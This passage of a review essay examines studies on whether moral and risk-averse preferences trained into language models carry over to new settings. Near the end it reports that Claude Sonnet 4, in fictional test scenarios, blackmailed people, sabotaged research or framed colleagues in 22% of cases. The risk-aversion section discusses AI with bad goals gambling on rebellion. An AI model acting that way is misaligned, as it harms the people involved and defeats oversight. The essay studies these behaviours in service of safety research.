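The scores depend only on the model's choices, so learning utilitarian vocabulary from the keyword reward cannot by itself explain the result. But the model may not have learned utilitarianism either, because a much simpler strategy could produce the same choices. Killing the wounded soldier is the utilitarian option and also breaks a familiar rule, so a model that had learned to pick the rule-breaking option would look utilitarian.

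A tester could separate the two explanations by changing the facts so that the soldier will never fight again. A utilitarian should then spare the soldier, while a habitual rule-breaker would not. An and Du did not try such variations or train a comparison model without the keyword reward. A habit of picking the first option might also raise the model's score, since the first action fits the duty-based theory in 74.7% of their evaluation scenarios. Because Claude supplied the target choices, the model could learn at most how Claude applies each theory.

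*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some language models gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much cruder reasoning. It proposes the term "moral ventriloquism" for models that learn the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it in people.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change in topic between training and testing in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained versions of Mistral-7B, another small model, on replies revised to fit a utilitarian, duty-based, virtue-based or "subordinate" constitution. The subordinate constitution told the model to defer to humans. Some versions were trained on many kinds of safety examples, while others were trained only on requests involving harassment or only on those involving illegal acts. Even the narrowly trained models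 became safer across a general benchmark, including on kinds of request the researchers had removed from their training.

The narrowly trained models also tended to endorse statements that matched their constitution. Agreeing with a statement such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules" is weaker evidence than a choice, because a model that had learned only the vocabulary could do it. For designers, the more useful finding is that the constitutions ranked differently on safety after broad training than after narrow training, so the theory that works best on familiar cases may not carry over best.

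### From numerical games to unrelated environments

*Pedagogical Games*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested whether a model can learn to behave morally from games that contain only numbers and no moral language. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on these games with explicit moral rewards, then placed it in interactive environments on unrelated subjects. It took up to 35% fewer harmful actions than before the training.

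The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players pay into a shared fund. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not produce it, which helps rule out the explanation that training on any game makes a model more passive and therefore less harmful.

One possible reason for the difference is that a player can do well in a two-player game by copying the partner's last move, which is of little use where there is no such partner. A public goods game makes the player's effect on a group more prominent. Suppose four players contribute to a fund that grows by half and is split equally among them. Each unit a player contributes returns 0.375 units to that player and 1.5 units to the whole group. A reward based on the group's total would teach the player to accept a personal loss for the benefit of others, which is useful in many more situations.

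The complexity of the game also had to match the model's capability, so a game that improved one model may not improve another. This may be because a weak model earns too little reward in a difficult game to learn from it, while a strong one can solve an easy game with a trick that works nowhere else.

### An economic model of moral motivation

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* took its moral content from the *homo moralis* formula described earlier. The full utility function is

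u(x, ŷ) = (1 − κ) · Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ) + κ · Σ η(x, x, ζ) π(ζ)

Here x is the agent's strategy and ŷ is what it expects other players to do. Each ζ is one way the game could unfold, η is the probability of ζ, and π(ζ) is the agent's payoff from it. Both sums run over every ζ. The first is the agent's expected payoff if the others play as it expects, and the second is its expected payoff if everyone used its strategy.

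The moral weight κ sets the balance between the two. At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and as κ approaches 1 it chooses actions based only on what would happen if everyone did the same. The other player's payoff does not appear in the formula, so this kind of morality resembles Kant's test of whether a rule could be universal, not altruism.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Each player is equally likely to have either role. If both cooperate, each earns 75 points, and if both defect, each earns 30. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the other player earns 10. The researchers assumed that the agent expects about as much cooperation from others as human players expected in an earlier experiment.

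| Strategy | Payoff against expected opponents | Payoff if everyone did this | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43.2 | 30 | 36.6 |
| Cooperate first, and return cooperation | 36.5 | 75 | 55.8 |

A selfish agent should defect, and an agent with κ = 0.5 should cooperate. Cooperation becomes the better strategy at a κ of about 0.13. The human players had an estimated κ of 0.10, so the researchers' moral agent puts much more weight on universal rules than people seem to.

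### What GPT-4o learned from one game

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o with κ = 0.5 and another with κ = 0. Each learned from 400 examples of this game with different payoffs, and every example included a step-by-step calculation of the best strategy. For comparison, they described the two outlooks in a prompt, without fine-tuning. With these prompts, the model cooperated often but changed its choices little when the payoffs changed.

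Within the game, the moral agent responded to payoffs. It returned cooperation every time in five of the six versions tested, but only 32% of the time in the sixth, compared with 90% for ordinary GPT-4o. In the sixth version, mutual cooperation earned each player 45, while exploitation earned the exploiter 90 and the exploited player 10, an average of 50. An agent that chooses actions based on what would happen if everyone did the same therefore has less reason to return cooperation.

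The formula carried over less well to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In one version, the responder could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. Accepting is better under the formula at either value of κ. But the moral agent accepted 2% of the time and the selfish agent never did, compared with 54% for ordinary GPT-4o and 81% for people. Training on a different game had made both agents worse at following their own formula in the ultimatum game.

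### Self-driving cars

The car dilemmas came from surveys that preceded the Moral Machine. When the choice was between one passenger and ten pedestrians, both trained agents and ordinary GPT-4o always said it was moral to sacrifice the passenger, so this question provided no evidence about the training. In a second set of questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives, or one that always protects its passengers, when riding with a family member or a coworker.

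| Respondent | Saves most lives: family | Saves most lives: coworker | Protects passengers: family | Protects passengers: coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 65.8 | 71.4 | 13.8 | 21.4 |
| Selfish agent | 20.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Moral agent | 65.9 | 67.0 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| People | 27 | 36.5 | 46.4 | 41.3 |

The moral agent's interest in the life-saving car hardly depended on who was in it, which the researchers point to as consistency. But its answers about that car were close to those of ordinary GPT-4o, so the moral training had changed little. The selfish agent changed more, but self-interest doesn't explain the change. A selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, and this agent had almost no interest in it.

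### Prices

In the pricing test, two copies of the same agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. Both firms would charge 1.47 if each maximised its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they colluded perfectly. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, which tends to encourage collusion, and the other emphasised competition. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

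| Agents | Long-run profit prompt | Competition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged customers the least under both prompts. The researchers consider a price below the competitive level consistent with Kantian preferences, but the utility function implies a price above it. The function counts only the agent's own profit and leaves out customers. If both firms charge the same price, each earns the most at 1.93. In a single round, two agents with κ = 0.5 should settle at about 1.71, well above the selfish price.

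The low prices therefore benefit customers, but they are weak evidence that the agents applied the formula in a new setting. The fine-tuning may instead have strengthened a less precise tendency towards moral behaviour that GPT-4o already had. That would also be a kind of generalisation, but researchers could not use the formula to predict the resulting behaviour, and predictability was the main reason for using a formula.

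### From small gambles to astronomical ones

The largest change of scale is in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to have bad goals, it might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Developers can afford to train only on small sums, so the plan depends on whether the preference carries over to enormous ones.

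Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. The target was a standard formula for constant risk aversion,

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is the amount of money in dollars. The even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to an agent with this utility, so it takes the certain $40. It still accepts good bets, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

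Zhang and colleagues trained the model on prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate" in the study, about 2% of the time. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

- about 70% with fine-tuning on worked answers, whether or not the examples included ties between options;
- 52% with direct preference optimisation;
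- 39% with activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

Four other models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, showed similar effects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference carries over, but not consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

The test is easier than its large prizes make it seem. Under the target formula, a 50% chance of $20 million and a 50% chance of nothing is worth only $69, because additional money soon adds almost no value. When every prize is huge, the right answer is nearly always the option with the lower chance of a bad outcome, so a model could answer correctly by following that rule without having learned the formula.

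This study provides evidence about preferences in general, not moral ones. The agent chooses between gambles over resources, and neither option breaks a promise or treats anyone unfairly. "Cooperate" is the researchers' label for the safer gamble. An agent could learn perfect risk aversion and still not care which family gets a housing unit. Risk aversion also has an exact formula that gives a right answer at any scale, whereas people disagree about what fairness requires even in ordinary cases. The study does show that a preference trained on small decisions can influence much larger ones, which a moral preference would also have to do.

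### Newer models and different formats

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuning methods from that study with character training, which teaches a model to behave like a character described in writing. The comparison used four newer models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to one copy of the model, which served as the teacher. The student model answered open-ended questions about business, charity and other subjects without seeing the description, and training moved its answers towards those the teacher would have given. Its training included none of the multiple-choice gambles used in the main test. On that test, the two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models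 improved much less.

The researchers then changed the format of the test, for instance by hiding the decision in a longer task or replacing exact probabilities with words such as "likely". On the changed tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked gambles. But on the Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better. Describing what the agent is like worked better than giving it procedures for particular situations. Character training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

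The strongest commercial models may already be somewhat risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% when a gamble was worth $10 on average and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol went from roughly nothing to 8%, while Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. A test at one scale therefore cannot establish how a model will behave at another. Because these models had no special training in risk aversion, the results do not show whether such training would carry over.

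### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Distance from training | Size of effect | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and Du | Short: new dilemmas from the same collection | Utilitarian score up from 0.207 to 0.964, duty-based from 0.207 to 0.657, no gain for virtue | People identified the ambiguous scenarios; Claude chose the target answers |
| *Pedagogical Games* | Long: from numerical games to unrelated environments | Up to 35% fewer harmful actions | None in the moral rewards, which the designers defined |
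| *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* | Long: from one game to car dilemmas and pricing | Moral agent's car choices barely changed; prices 6% to 11% below GPT-4o's | Only players' expectations about each other |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same kind of choice, with vastly larger sums | Safe choices up from 2% to about 70% | None; a formula supplied the answers |

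The four studies measure their effects differently, so the effect sizes do not show which method generalises best. The two studies with the largest numbers also used the tests most similar to their training. None of the four trained a model on people's own moral choices or judgments, so they show how far an assigned preference can carry over, not one learned from people. Learning a preference from people would add another problem, because examples of human choices often fit several values at once, as in the Deep Value Benchmark.

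### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. An and Du's model has 4 billion parameters, and the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested has 14 billion. GPT-4o is much larger but dates from 2024. There appears to be no published test of this kind on the largest models of 2026.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They placed the models in fictional situations where they could advance a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers then compared several kinds of training data:

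| Training data | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Refusals in very similar situations | 15% |
| Refusals in similar situations, with more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, because a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet this data worked as well as the largest set of situations similar to the test, while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

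The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step where Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, misconduct rose to 19%. This fits the idea that examples carry over better when they include the reasons for a choice. It does not prove that the model acts for those reasons, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They have seen improvements from using these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, but they note that they have no systematic evidence on how the effect changes with scale and that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

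The text a model is trained on before moral training can also change what it learns from that training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about their intended values, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. Models whose documents covered different values learned different values from the same examples. Developers may therefore be able to use such documents to indicate which value the examples should teach, but they cannot tell from the examples alone which values a model will apply in a new situation.
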